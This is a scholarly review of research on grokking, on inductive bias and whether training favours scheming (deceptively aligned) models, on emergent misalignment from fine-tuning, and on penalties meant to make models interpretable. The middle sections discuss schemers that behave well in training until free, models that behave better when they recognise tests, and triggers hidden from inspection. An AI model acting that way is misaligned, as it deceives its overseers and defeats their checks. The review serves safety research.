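Such a model uses whatever features its random starting weights compute. It can fit the training data with these features, but it will generalise badly if they do not suit the task. Later in training, the features change and test error falls.

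To test this, Kumar and colleagues multiplied the network's output by a constant. A large constant lets tiny changes to the weights fit the data, so training stays lazy for longer. Lowering the constant removed the delay in the Transformer that Nanda and colleagues studied and in a network that classifies handwritten digits. Kumar and colleagues also produced grokking with plain gradient descent and no weight decay, including on addition modulo 23, and the overall size of the weights increased during grokking.

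These results and the circuit theory may be compatible. *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) treats weight decay as triggering or speeding up the change from lazy training to feature learning. But the networks of Nanda and colleagues never grokked without weight decay or some similar constraint, and lazy training at the start does not explain why.

Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025), in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, found that rounding error can stall learning. Classifiers usually turn scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their total. After fitting every example, a network can keep lowering its loss by scaling up all its scores, which changes none of its answers. Eventually the term for the right answer becomes so much larger than the others that the computer rounds them away.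 (In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, adding a number much smaller than 0.0000001 to 1 leaves 1 unchanged.) The computed loss is then exactly zero, much of the gradient disappears, and learning stalls.

They tested this by changing the arithmetic. Using more precise numbers delayed the stall. Replacing softmax with a function that grows linearly instead of exponentially prevented it, and networks then grokked without weight decay on addition modulo 113 and other standard tasks, again with growing weights. Removing the useless scaling from each training step eliminated most of the delay. Giving the network each number as a random 14-digit binary code, which made the training pairs harder to memorise, had the same effect, so modular addition evidently does not cause grokking by itself.

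### The size of the weights

An earlier theory attributed grokking to the weight norm, a measure of the overall size of a network's weights. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, argued that a network can fit its training data at any sufficiently large norm but generalises only in a middle range. A network that starts with large weights therefore fits the data early but generalises only after the weights shrink into that range. Using this theory, they produced grokking on images, text and molecules, and eliminated it on arithmetic.

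The networks that grokked with growing weights show that a falling norm is not necessary. It could still matter when training uses weight decay, which Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026) tested in *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*. When the norm was free to change, their networks grokked at nearly the same value every time, within 1–2% across a twofold range of training data. The researchers then held the norm fixed by rescaling the weights after every step. The networks still grokked at whatever norm they were held to, but holding it 10% above that value roughly doubled the time they took, so stopping such a run early would make a long delay look like a failure to grok.

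In these networks, the weight norm controls when grokking happens but not whether it does. Layer normalisation, a rescaling step common in Transformers, changes this effect because the size of the weights no longer determines the size of the output.

Most of the same team had already derived a formula for the delay in ordinary training with weight decay, in *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026). If N₁ is the squared norm when the network has memorised the data and N₂ the squared norm after it generalises, then

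delay ∝ log(N₁/N₂) / (learning rate × weight decay)

A forecasting method based on this was off by 35% on average. That is a rough answer to the timing question Nanda and colleagues left open, but only for small tasks like theirs.

### Which explanations survive

Some models grok even though they have no competing circuits and learn no features. Miller, O'Neill and Bui observed grokking in linear regression (*Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, 2023), and *To Grok Grokking* (2026) proves that it can occur in ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on large weights.

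The earlier regression on a single example, with features (1, 2) and output 5, shows how test error can fall long after training error. Suppose training starts from weights (4, −2) instead of zero. Gradient descent quickly reaches (5, 0), which fits the example perfectly. The gradient of the training error is zero there, but a weak weight decay slowly moves the weights along the line of solutions towards the shortest one, (1, 2). If those weights predict new examples better, the test error falls during this slow movement.

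Gning and Dohmatob (2026), in *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon*, solved a model that groks without any weight decay. One of its input features always reveals the right label but is very faint, with strength ε. The rest are irrelevant, although chance patterns in them help to fit the training labels. The model picks up those chance patterns quickly and takes a time of order 1/ε to learn the useful feature. Weight decay of strength λ leaves the useful feature with a final weight of

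1 − λ/(εq), or zero if this is negative

where q is roughly the share of the training labels that the irrelevant features cannot account for. Too much weight decay therefore prevents generalisation altogether.

These results count against a single cause of grokking. Grokking seems to need a fast way of fitting the training data that generalises badly, and a slower process that leads to a solution that generalises better. The slower process can be shrinking weights, changing features or the strengthening of a faint signal. Circuit efficiency remains a good explanation for networks trained with weight decay, where it made risky predictions that came true. Leon (2026) reaches a similar conclusion in *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Facilitating Grokking in Multilayer Perceptrons*, citing a survey by Bertolotti and Cazzola that found uneven support for the main explanations across tasks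 and settings. Leon adds that some of these explanations may describe the same process at different levels.

The effect is also fragile. Manir and Rupa (2026), in *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking*, trained networks on addition modulo 97 from five random starts per setting. Four of the two-layer networks generalised between 20,000 and 210,000 steps after fitting the training data, and the fifth had not done so when training ended at 400,000 steps. All five four-layer networks failed. Depth alone does not explain these failures, because wider four-layer networks with weaker weight decay and a higher learning rate grokked every time. Hardware can also matter. Ootani (2026), in *Small Enough to Know Everything*, reports that changing only how the computer handled rounding altered the outcome for 16–19% of random starts, while the overall success rate stayed about the same. A single run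 is therefore weak evidence for any of these theories.

### Is grokking a form of double descent?

Grokking and double descent look alike. In Power and colleagues' division run, the test loss rose from about step 100 to step 100,000 and then fell again, which is double descent over training time. In 2023, Davies, Langosco and Krueger proposed that both effects arise because networks learn different patterns at different speeds, and training eventually favours some slowly learned patterns that generalise better. They also showed grokking as a function of model size instead of training time, the first such demonstration according to *To Grok Grokking*.

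This has lasted as a loose description, and Varma and colleagues acknowledge that their own conditions for grokking closely resemble it. The claim that grokking and double descent are the same phenomenon is less well supported. Double descent peaks near the interpolation threshold, whereas Gning and Dohmatob's model can grok far from its threshold. Grokking is delayed further near the threshold because the weights on irrelevant features take longer to settle. Truong and colleagues also argue, from a linear model of double descent, that the two transitions follow different mathematical laws.

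### From arithmetic to language models

There is little evidence of a similar delay in pretraining, when a language model learns from huge amounts of text. *Omnigrok* included a language task, and Truong and colleagues cite a report of grokking on film reviews, but neither result comes from pretraining. *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?* (2025) is one of the few papers to examine the question.

There are reasons to doubt that pretraining would produce one dramatic jump. Grokking needs a dataset small enough to memorise, and Kumar and colleagues point out that with unlimited data the training and test losses fall together. Varma and colleagues add that a language model needs many circuits, for tasks such as spelling, grammar and arithmetic, which probably differ widely in efficiency and speed of learning. Arithmetic networks jump because they have only two solutions, an inefficient one that they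 learn quickly and an efficient one that they learn slowly. A language model could still grok a narrow skill for which it has few examples, but this would barely affect its overall loss.

Ootani tested whether findings from tiny networks hold in larger ones, using networks of 12,000, one million and 50 million parameters and fixing the criteria for success in advance. Two of three regularities, both concerning the task, held at every size. The first was a limit on test accuracy, calculated from the information in the training examples, which none of 144 runs significantly exceeded. The second was that networks grok later when the two inputs use conflicting codes for the same numbers. This conflict impaired larger networks more: at one level of conflict, 7 of 12 of the smallest networks grokked but none of the largest did. The third regularity, an ideal middle strength of weight decay, did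 not reappear even in the smallest networks once the training procedure changed. All the tasks were tiny, so the study provides no evidence about networks that learn from text.

Modular addition is unusually easy to explain. People already know the mathematics of waves on a circle and the right answer to every input, so Nanda and colleagues could recognise the circuit when they found it. Even so, the analysis took a great deal of manual work. A large language model has no short list of inputs to check, and its circuits may overlap or have no familiar description. A network that only adds also has hardly any room for behaviour its developers did not intend, so this work passes the first two tests of understanding, but the third remains untried. The clearest lesson for larger models is about inductive bias. Whether these networks ended up memorising or adding depended on the amount of data,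 weight decay, output scale and sometimes numerical rounding. Anyone who wants to predict a large model's aims from what training favours will have to account for such details.

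## Predicting a large model's aims from what training favours

Suppose a network is trained to tell blue shapes of one kind from red shapes of another, then tested on the same shapes with their colours swapped. A rule based on colour or shape would fit the training data equally well, but networks consistently use colour. Anyone who knew this could predict how a new network would classify the swapped shapes without looking at its weights. Hubinger (2022), in *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, hoped to predict a large model's aims in the same way. One model might do well in training because it shares its trainers' aims. Another might have different aims but behave as its trainers intend until it is free to pursue its own, which researchers call deceptive alignment or scheming. The two would behave identically in training, so which one developers got would depend on inductive bias, the tendency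 of training to favour some solutions over others that fit the data equally well.

### The argument from simplicity

Hubinger had sketched the case three years earlier, in *Understanding “Deep Double Descent”*. A bias towards simple solutions should favour models that search for ways to achieve a goal, because search is a compact way to produce a lot of good behaviour. Biases towards simplicity and speed should also favour proxies, which are goals that correlate with the intended one in training but are easier to store or check. He suspected these biases might favour scheming as well.

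Hubinger's talk filled this in. It assumes training so varied that only a model that fully understands what its trainers want can do well. Such a model has three parts, and its simplicity is the length of the code needed to write them down:

total length = knowledge of the world + planning procedure + goal

Every successful model needs much the same knowledge and planning ability, so models differ in complexity mainly because of their goals. A model that holds the trainers' goal directly has to store every detail of it. A model that aims to find out what the trainers want needs a reliable way of identifying that, which is also hard to specify. A duckling that follows the first thing it sees, for example, may end up following a person instead of its mother. A schemer can store a goal as short as "gold coins, for ever", because it will work out when planning that playing along now brings more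 coins later. Its goal doesn't get longer as the trainers' goal gets more complicated, so at some point the schemer becomes the simplest of the three.

That argument assumes that every training run ends in much the same solution. Hubinger made another for the case where the path training takes affects the result. In it, a model picks up rough proxies for the training goal early on, as when an agent in the video game CoinRun learned to run to the right because the coin was always there. Correcting these proxies takes many small steps, each of which helps less than the last. Once the model understands that it is in training, a single change brings most of the same benefit. The model starts to care about its proxies over the long term, so it does what training rewards in order to serve them. Gradient descent then stops correcting the proxies, because doing so would no longer improve the model's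 performance in training.

He leaned slightly towards the view that the route training takes doesn't matter, partly because grokking networks seemed to end up with the exact algorithm regardless of what had happened earlier. This evidence looks weaker now that changing the random start or the rounding is known to affect whether some networks grok before training ends.

The bigger problem is that short code isn't necessarily what gradient descent finds. One commenter on *Inductive biases stick around* objected that goal-seeking programs and trained networks could both be compressible without overlapping, just as cats and dogs are both mammals. Another pointed out that a search loop is short in ordinary code because it reruns the same lines. A basic network uses each weight once per input, so it would have to learn each round of the loop separately. Transformers reuse their weights for each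 word, but within a single pass they can't feed one round's result back through the same weights.

### Would a preference for speed favour honesty?

Scheming takes extra computation, because the model has to work out that cooperating during training serves its real goal. *The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive* (2022) argued that a well-tuned preference for fast computation could therefore largely prevent the kind of scheming that simplicity favours. If scheming instead depends mainly on the path training takes, developers would only need to get the model's aims right early on, before it could deceive anyone, which the post describes as a much more tractable problem.

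Hubinger agreed that schemers are slower but thought that selecting for speed would hurt performance too much for developers to do it. His evidence was double descent, in which test error peaks at the smallest network that fits its data. This is a poor argument, because the number of parameters is at best a rough stand-in for computing time, and the cause of the peak in regression has nothing to do with speed. His better argument was that developers build bigger models because more computation makes them better. He also observed that a network's size usually caps its computation, which is different from rewarding it for using less. Developers would therefore probably have to add a real preference for speed and accept somewhat worse performance.

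He made one testable prediction. If his explanation of double descent is right, the effect should disappear when researchers admit candidate models in order of simplicity instead of size.

### The counting argument

Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, put the chance of scheming at about 25%, given standard training methods and goal-directed models sophisticated enough to scheme. Much of his case rests on the wide variety of goals that would motivate it. In its strict form, the counting argument runs:

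1. A model that isn't scheming needs a fairly specific goal to score well in training.
2. A schemer can score well with almost any long-term goal.
3. So there are more high-scoring schemers than high-scoring models of other kinds.
4. So, other things being equal, training will probably produce a schemer.

Carlsmith preferred a looser version of the argument. He argued that there seem to be many ways for a model to end up scheming, so the possibility deserves real weight unless someone can explain why training would avoid it.

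Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, replied that the same reasoning would prove that networks never generalise. Their example is a network that learned to add numbers of up to four digits from 992 problems. There are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible answers, so the number of functions that fit the training data perfectly is

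19,999^(100,000,000 − 992)

Almost all of these get nearly every new problem wrong, yet the network generalised. Networks can also fail to generalise. When Tom Goldstein and colleagues rewarded networks for doing badly on held-back data, the networks reached near-perfect training accuracy but did no better than chance on test data. Their weights were often close to those of networks that generalise.

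Belrose and Pope blamed the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to every outcome when there is no reason to favour one. Without it, they saw little reason to expect scheming and put its probability at perhaps 0.1% or less. *Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026) makes the same objection with a geometry puzzle. Draw an equilateral triangle inside a circle, with its corners on the circle, then draw a random chord. The probability that the chord is longer than a side of the triangle is 1/3 if you choose its two ends at random, 1/2 if you choose its midpoint at random along a radius, and 1/4 if you choose its midpoint at random anywhere in the circle. "Most possible goals" is just as ambiguous until someone specifies how training picks goals. The post still allows that a count is some evidence. One critic replied that friendly goals would be rare under almost any reasonable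 way of counting. The reply was that legs would also be rare among all the DNA sequences that could build something as clever as a mouse, yet evolution regularly produces legs.

In the discussion of Belrose and Pope's essay, Hubinger replied that they had counted the wrong things, because training searches over weights, and many settings of the weights can compute the same function. A commenter gave a simplified example in which a network is a program of one megabyte, or 8 million bits. If a table of memorised answers takes up half of it, the other 4 million bits can be anything, which gives 2^4,000,000 versions. If a general rule takes up one kilobyte, 7,992,000 bits are free, which gives 2^7,992,000 versions. By this count, networks that generalise far outnumber those that memorise. The commenter cautioned that the free bits only have to do nothing during training and might do something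 later.

This saves the counting argument by turning it into the simplicity argument. Another commenter asked what counting adds if simplicity determines the weight of each possibility. It also raises again the doubt about whether code length describes what gradient descent favours. Hubinger acknowledged in the same discussion that he had no airtight proof and that many of his assumptions could be wrong.

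Carlsmith gave a better reply, which was that networks generalise because training favours some property, and this counts against scheming only if schemers lack that property. It isn't obvious that they do, since a schemer pursues the same goal during and after training. Belrose and Pope did suggest two properties that schemers might lack. Networks tend to learn functions whose output changes little when the input changes little, but a schemer has to change its behaviour drastically on a subtle sign that it is free. Deep networks also behave like collections of shallower ones, which would struggle with long chains of if-then reasoning. Experiments on real networks can test both claims, which matter far more than whether the principle of indifference is valid.

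The two sides also read the CoinRun agent differently. Moving the coin in about 2 per cent of training episodes was enough to make the agent go for it, which suggests that a little extra data can rule out many wrong goals. But that agent was far too simple to scheme, and a schemer would have gone for the coin in every episode, whatever it wanted.

### Emergent misalignment

Since 2025, experiments on language models have provided a real case of two solutions that fit the same examples. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models (trained finished models further on a small dataset) to write code with security holes. The models then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect now called emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) recounts that most of the effect disappeared when the researchers presented the same code as material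 for a security course. The models had evidently picked up something about the intent behind the code. Learning only to write insecure code would also have fitted the data, so why did training produce something broader?

One answer is that the broad solution is easier to learn. Soligo and colleagues reported this in 2026, using measures of efficiency and stability, according to *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026). Zhang and colleagues looked for the narrow solution by fine-tuning a 32-billion-parameter model on risky financial advice while raising and lowering the learning rate on different schedules. They hoped some runs would settle in a different low point of the loss landscape, which is how the loss varies with the model's weights. No run fitted the advice as well while staying much better behaved elsewhere, and the apparent differences shrank as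 the researchers tested more answers. That fits Soligo's finding, but all the runs may have ended in the same low point, and the experiment used only one model and one dataset.

Some of the effect may occur because further training of any kind weakens earlier safety training, rather than because the model learns to be harmful. When the same team fine-tuned models on chemistry answers from a question-and-answer site, the most downvoted answers caused more broad misalignment than the most upvoted ones, but the upvoted ones also caused some.

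Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, came closest to predicting how far the misalignment would spread. Before fine-tuning, they recorded a model's internal activity on 822 test prompts and measured each prompt's distance from the average of the training prompts. After fine-tuning, the closer prompts drew more harmful answers. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the average rank correlation between distance and harmfulness was −0.73 (−1 would be perfect), compared with −0.07 for the models before fine-tuning. This somewhat overstates the method's accuracy, because the researchers averaged the scores of up to 20 prompts at a time and reported the best layer for each model, although many layers showed the pattern. The method requires access to the model's internal activity, but not an analysis of its circuits.

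Changing the format of the examples but not their content, for instance by turning bad medical advice into code, cut the rate of misaligned answers by 52.5% on average. Li and colleagues used this to argue against the popular explanation that fine-tuning switches on a general "evil persona". In one model, the internal directions linked to misalignment were similar after training on bad medical and bad financial advice (0.77, where 1 is identical), but those for medical advice and insecure code were unrelated (−0.04). Removing the insecure-code direction from the medical-advice model made that model worse.

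*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* reports nearly the opposite. It found a small set of directions that four unrelated domains shared and that existed before fine-tuning. Blocking them throughout fine-tuning cut broad misalignment from 27.7% to zero, and adding them to an untouched model raised it as high as 45.4%. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) also found that three of the five most important attention heads, the parts that move information between words, recurred in every fine-tuned model it compared. A shared persona may well exist for some kinds of data and not others. The obvious test is to find the directions using advice data, block them while fine-tuning on code, and see whether the misalignment still appears.

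Turner and colleagues had earlier reported a sharp transition during training as a model became misaligned. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter model on bad financial advice, then good, then bad again, and tracked the direction in which its newly added weights moved. The direction turned suddenly around step 200 of the first phase but not in the later phases, and such turns did not consistently match changes in behaviour. About 40 good examples seemed to reverse the misalignment and protect the model against the second round of bad advice, but the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. When the team matched their lengths, the model became misaligned again.

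Even the size of the effect is uncertain. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites evidence that the measured rate changes substantially when the same answers are scored with a different judge or cut-off. It also calls the reason for the broad generalisation an open question.

### Predictions and explanations after the fact

Betley's team found emergent misalignment by accident. Nobody had predicted it from a theory of inductive bias, and the explanations came afterwards. Li's distance uses only information available before fine-tuning, but a fair test of it would fix the layer and method in advance and apply them to new models.

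The results partly support both sides. A general tendency to do harm may be simpler to specify than one confined to code, as Hubinger's reasoning would suggest. But these models are openly misaligned and learned to be so from harmful examples, so they are not schemers. Li's finding that behaviour changes most on nearby prompts fits Belrose and Pope's claim that networks are biased towards gradual functions. It fits less well with their remark that deep learning favours networks that generalise as people want. A commenter had already objected that the biases have nothing to do with what people want, and that engineers just learn to anticipate them and adjust the data.

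In his talk, Hubinger guessed that testers would catch some early schemers by giving them staged opportunities to misbehave, that this would stop working once models recognised the traps, and that training against the misbehaviour would mostly teach models to hide it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaved better in tests it recognised as tests, which fits the second guess, but a model can behave well under observation without having any long-term plan.

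Better tests are easy to describe, but they all require someone to recognise a schemer. If Hubinger is right about simplicity, scheming should become more common as the trainers' goal becomes more complicated, with the model's ability held constant. If the advocates of speed are right, penalising a model for computation should make scheming rarer. A few clear cases that nobody had planted would be hard to reconcile with Belrose and Pope's 0.1%. But a good schemer behaves perfectly throughout training, so researchers would have to look inside the model to recognise one, which this approach was supposed to make unnecessary. Hubinger concluded that developers would have to change what training favours, and that rewarding good behaviour could not do this alone.

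## Training penalties meant to make models easier to understand

Developers can try to make training favour models that people can understand by adding a transparency regulariser to the loss:

loss = task error + λ × opacity

Opacity here is a score computed from the model, and the penalty weight λ sets how much accuracy the developers will trade for a lower score. Gradient descent optimizes this score rather than how easy the model is to understand, so the penalty's effect depends on how opacity is measured.

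These penalties rely on many different networks doing a task about equally well. If some of those networks are easier to understand, a penalty might steer training towards one of them with little loss of performance. In *One Way to Think About ML Transparency*, Barnett suggested picking an algorithm that people already understand and penalising the network when that algorithm imitates it badly.

### Networks that a decision tree can imitate

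Wu, Hughes and colleagues (2017), in *Beyond Sparsity*, did this with decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a patient is over 64. Their method, tree regularisation, has five steps:

1. Run the network on a set of reference examples and record its yes-or-no predictions.
2. Fit a decision tree that reproduces those predictions, whether or not they are correct.
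3. Count the questions that the tree asks about each example and take the average. This average path length is the opacity score.
4. Train a second network to estimate the score from the first network's weights.
5. Add λ times the estimate to the loss and carry on training, updating the second network from time to time.

The fourth step is needed because a tiny change in the weights usually leaves the tree unchanged, while a slightly larger one can change it abruptly. The true score therefore has no slope for gradient descent to follow, but the second network's estimate does.

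Suppose a tree reaches an answer for half of the examples after one question and for the rest after two. Its average path length is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 1.5. In a full tree with three levels, every example takes 3 questions. With λ = 0.1, the two penalties are 0.15 and 0.30, so the network with the deeper tree has the lower total loss only if its task error is lower by more than 0.15.

*Optimizing for Interpretability in Deep Neural Networks with Tree Regularization* (Wu, Parbhoo and colleagues, 2021) reports the fullest results. On artificial data with a known rule, a strong penalty produced a tree of three questions that matched the rule. Seven of ten runs gave the same tree, and the other three gave similar ones. With a weak penalty, the trees varied widely from run to run.

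The real tasks included predicting outcomes for patients with sepsis or HIV and identifying certain sounds in recorded speech. The researchers measured accuracy by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. On the sepsis and speech tasks, networks with the tree penalty scored 0.05 to 0.15 higher than networks with ordinary weight penalties when both needed trees with paths of 20 to 30 questions. The tree-penalty networks also did better than decision trees trained directly on the data. But a path of 20 questions is hard to follow by hand, and the trees the researchers showed a sepsis clinician were much smaller.

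He found one of the trees sensible because it predicted the need for a ventilator from measures of breathing. Another, which predicted deaths in hospital, gave some young patients without organ failure a high risk and some with organ failure a low one. That prompted ideas about what the data had left out. This kind of discovery would have helped with the pneumonia model that rated patients with asthma as safer. But the odd rule may have come from the tree and not from the network. Across the tasks, the trees agreed with their networks on 81% to 93% of test examples, and agreement was lowest for deaths in hospital.

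The penalty also slowed training. It raised the time for one pass through the speech data from 2,117 seconds to 3,977, and through the sepsis data from 822 to 2,015. Updating the second network only once every 25 passes brought the average for speech down to about 2,191 seconds. Scaling to larger networks is a harder problem, because the second network takes every weight of the first as an input. Wu and colleagues got this working for networks with hundreds of units. Xu expected penalties to scale well provided that they were quick to compute, which this one is not.

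### Why not just use the tree?

Commenters on Barnett's post asked why anyone would keep the network if the tree is readable and nearly as accurate. They suggested treating the method as a roundabout way of training decision trees. Wu and colleagues did not want perfect agreement, because they wanted the network to depart from the tree on examples that a small tree handles badly. This is a reasonable answer if the only goal is accuracy, but any accuracy the network adds comes entirely from examples where it disagrees with the tree, and the tree does not explain those cases.

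Alex Flint made this objection in *Search versus design* (2020), an essay on building systems that people can understand. The 2017 work reported that the tree and the network agreed on about 85–90% of test examples in one task. Someone investigating a surprising prediction might well be looking at one of the remaining examples, where the tree gives the opposite answer. Flint's main and more basic complaint was that the penalty makes the network's outputs resemble those of a tree but doesn't give the network a tree-like structure inside. For this reason, Xu dismissed tree regularisation as a way of making networks more interpretable.

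Flint is right about the mechanism. A small tree can still help someone predict the network's answers on familiar kinds of input, which is the first of the three tests of understanding, but it doesn't help with the third. Hubinger's RSA-2048 model would behave normally on every reference example, so the tree would contain no question about the secret factors and the hidden behaviour would not increase the penalty.

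Barnett largely conceded the point. He said he was not proposing tree regularisation as a safety method and that it was hard to see how it could be one. He wanted some penalty that would make a network easier to inspect, and he didn't think people would necessarily have to extract the algorithm used to define the penalty. When a commenter asked what to do if something went wrong in one of the cases of disagreement, he said he had no good answer ready.

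A network can also reach an opacity of zero by giving every patient the same prediction, because a tree needs no questions to reproduce it. Task error normally prevents this across the whole dataset but not within a small part of it. Wu and colleagues warned that a network could shorten its average path by ignoring an entire group of patients.

A regional penalty divides the inputs into regions, fits a decision tree to each, and penalises the longest average path. Suppose the average paths in two regions are 1 and 5. Giving every input in the first region the same prediction would cut that region's average to 0, which would lower a penalty on the mean from 3 to 2.5 but leave a penalty on the larger average at 5. On four public datasets, the regional penalty gave the best predictions among models with short trees. A network can still lower this penalty by oversimplifying its most complicated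 region, so the loophole is only partly closed.

### Making explanations more accurate

Many explanation tools describe a model near one input at a time. LIME, a popular one, fits a linear formula to the model's outputs around a chosen input, so that a user can read off how much each feature matters there. If the model curves sharply, the formula will be wrong. Plumb, Al-Shedivat and colleagues (2020), in *Regularizing Black-box Models for Improved Interpretability*, trained networks to be easier to explain in this way, and called the method ExpO. It draws on two measures, both of which are better when lower. If f is the model, g the linear formula fitted around x, and e(x) the explanation given at x, they are

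fidelity = average of (g(x′) − f(x′))² over inputs x′ near x

stability = average of ‖e(x) − e(x′)‖² over the same inputs

If a model with one feature computes f(x) = x² and is sampled at −1, 0 and 1, the best-fitting straight line is flat at a height of 2/3, and the average squared gap between the line and the model is 2/9, or about 0.22. For f(x) = 100x, the gap is zero. Unlike an ordinary smoothness penalty, the fidelity penalty therefore discourages curvature but not steepness. It needs no second network, because the line-fitting formula is differentiable and gradient descent can use it directly. The stability version discourages large changes in the model's output near each training example.

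On seven regression datasets, the fidelity penalty made explanations of new examples more accurate, often cutting their error by more than half. Prediction error fell on three datasets and stayed about the same on the other four. Explanations from a second tool, which defines "nearby" differently, also generally improved.

Plumb and colleagues then checked whether people could use the explanations. They asked participants to raise a model's estimate of a house price to a target by changing one feature at a time, with the names of the features hidden. The 54 participants whose results they kept took 8.00 steps on average with the penalised model and 11.45 with an ordinary one. Twenty-eight found the penalised model's explanations more useful, 11 preferred the ordinary model's, and the rest had no preference. (Some who preferred the ordinary model liked reaching the target quickly, and its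 erratic jumps probably helped.)

This is good evidence that fidelity and stability remain useful measures after training has optimised them. But the task was close to what fidelity measures, since both concern how the output responds to small changes in the input. Plumb and colleagues also caution that local explanations can make people trust a model too much.

A different penalty, the L1 penalty, can make explanations worse. *Improved Predictive Performance and Interpretability for Mesomorphic Neural Networks* (2026) is about networks that produce a new set of weights for each input and predict by adding up the weighted features. The weights are meant to explain the prediction, and the L1 penalty is meant to keep that explanation short by penalizing the weights' total size.

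Suppose the true rule is 2x₁ + 3x₂ and the input is (1, 2), so the answer is 8. The weights (2, 3) match the rule, and their sizes add up to 5. The weights (0, 4) also give 8, but their sizes add up to only 4, so they incur a smaller penalty even though they wrongly imply that the first feature doesn't matter. Because the network can produce different weights for every input, it can predict every answer correctly while giving false explanations. To address this, the paper adds a local fidelity term, which can penalise explanations that give wrong answers for nearby inputs. If the first feature rises to 1.1, for example, the true answer becomes 8.2, but the weights (0, 4) still give 8.

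### Telling a model which inputs to use

Some penalties target what the explanation contains. *Right for the Right Reasons* (2017), by Andrew Ross and colleagues, penalised a network for being sensitive to features that a person had marked as irrelevant. Doctors could have used a similar penalty to stop the pneumonia model from treating asthma as protective, but only if they had already noticed the problem.

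*Interpretability-Guided Bi-objective Optimization* (2026) lets experts specify which of two features should matter more, and by how much. For each pair, let d be the average difference in importance across a batch of examples, and let the experts allow anything from ε to δ. The penalty is

max(ε − d, 0) + max(d − δ, 0)

If the permitted range is 0.1 to 0.5, a difference of 0.3 adds no penalty and a difference of −0.2 adds a penalty of 0.3. Because d is an average, correct orderings for some patients can offset wrong ones for others. *Interpretable Multiple Myeloma Prognosis with Observational Medical Outcomes Partnership Data* (2026) takes a more direct approach to predicting survival with multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. One of its two penalties penalises a neural network for differing from a separate model that is interpretable by design.

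These methods can stop a model from relying on something that experts know to be spurious. They are less useful for finding out what a model has learned. If training has pushed the importance scores to match what doctors expect, a match is weak evidence that the model reasons as doctors do.

*The Quadrilateral Loss* (2026) asks for less from the experts. It penalises interactions, which occur when the effect of one feature depends on the value of another. A model of two features without interactions satisfies

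f(a, b) + f(a′, b′) = f(a, b′) + f(a′, b)

for any values of a, a′, b and b′, and a person can understand it by looking at one curve for each feature. The experiments removed most interactions at little cost in accuracy, and nearly all of the loss came from suppressing the last few. On some small datasets, a moderate penalty made the network both simpler and more accurate. The gain was clear for data on wine but marginal for data on concrete, and it suggests that those interactions had been fitting noise. The measure also shows how far the finished network still is from having no interactions, so users know how much the curves leave out.

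### Splitting a network into modules

The penalties described so far constrain what a network computes but not how it is organised internally, which was Flint's complaint. Other penalties act on the connections, in the hope that researchers can study a network one part at a time. (Forcing most weights to zero has a similar aim, but belongs with models built to be readable.) In 2021, Daniel Filan and colleagues divided networks into groups of neurons with strong connections inside each group and weak ones between groups. According to CHAI (2021), the research centre where several of them worked, they also tried regularisation to make the divisions cleaner.

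In *Seeing is Believing*, Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023) borrowed an idea from brains by giving each neuron a position in space and penalising long connections more than short ones. They also swapped neurons during training to shorten the connections further. On simple tasks, this produced networks whose diagrams showed recognisable modules. *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* (2025) extended the method to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards.

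A more direct penalty comes from Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Training of Neural Networks aids Interpretability*. They assigned the neurons in a layer to groups before training and measured

clusterability = (sum of squared weights within groups) / (sum of all squared weights)

If a layer has two weights of 2 within groups and two weights of 1 between them, its clusterability is (4 + 4)/(4 + 4 + 1 + 1), or 0.8, because the weights are squared. Training penalises low clusterability, which pushes the score towards 1. Ordinary networks score low. The best division of a CIFAR-10 image classifier into two groups reached about 0.6, while a random division would give 0.5. With the penalty, a small Transformer learned modular addition perfectly with its groups completely separate. It seemed to use the same rotation method that Nanda and colleagues had found.

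Separate groups do not necessarily do separate jobs. The revised version of the paper by Golechha and colleagues reports that modular networks are no more specialised than ordinary ones, though they do form smaller circuits. The first version, from February 2025, had reported that the groups specialised. One group in the image classifier seemed to handle deer and another trucks, and most predictions of a modular version of GPT-2 appeared to depend on only one or two groups.

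The first version's appendix already gave a reason to doubt the GPT-2 results. For each prediction, the researchers tested each of four groups with the other three switched off and counted how many failed. All four failed on about 30% of samples in the ordinary model and about 1% in the modular one. If most groups can make the prediction alone, they may be duplicating the same computation.

The smaller circuits are easier to analyse. In the first version, circuits in ordinary CIFAR-10 classifiers had 61% more parameters on average than those in modular ones. But the researchers use size as a proxy for how easy a circuit is to understand, and a small circuit can still be baffling. In his comment on *Transparency Trichotomy*, Wentworth had asked whether clusterability matters for the kind of understanding that could rule out bad behaviour, and said he had no idea. The reversal on specialisation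 doesn't strengthen the case that clusterability matters for this.

### How much pressure can a measure take?

Wentworth expected any stand-in for understanding to fail once training optimised it. Xu accepted that Goodhart's law applies but thought that gradient descent would exert fairly weak pressure. He was more worried that a model with its own aims would deliberately influence its training so that the measure no longer tracked what it was meant to measure. He advised using measures that are easy to satisfy, such as whether a broad property is present, because they create less pressure to exploit loopholes. However, people learn little about a model from its passing such a test.

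The results from small networks fall between these positions. A network could score well on the tree penalty by making a constant prediction, and on the L1 penalty on explanations by presenting a false set of weights, without becoming clearer in either case. In ExpO, the explanations remained faithful to the model, at least for the use that Plumb and colleagues tested. Training lowers the penalty whether or not the model becomes clearer, so distinguishing these cases required a separate check, such as the study with house prices.

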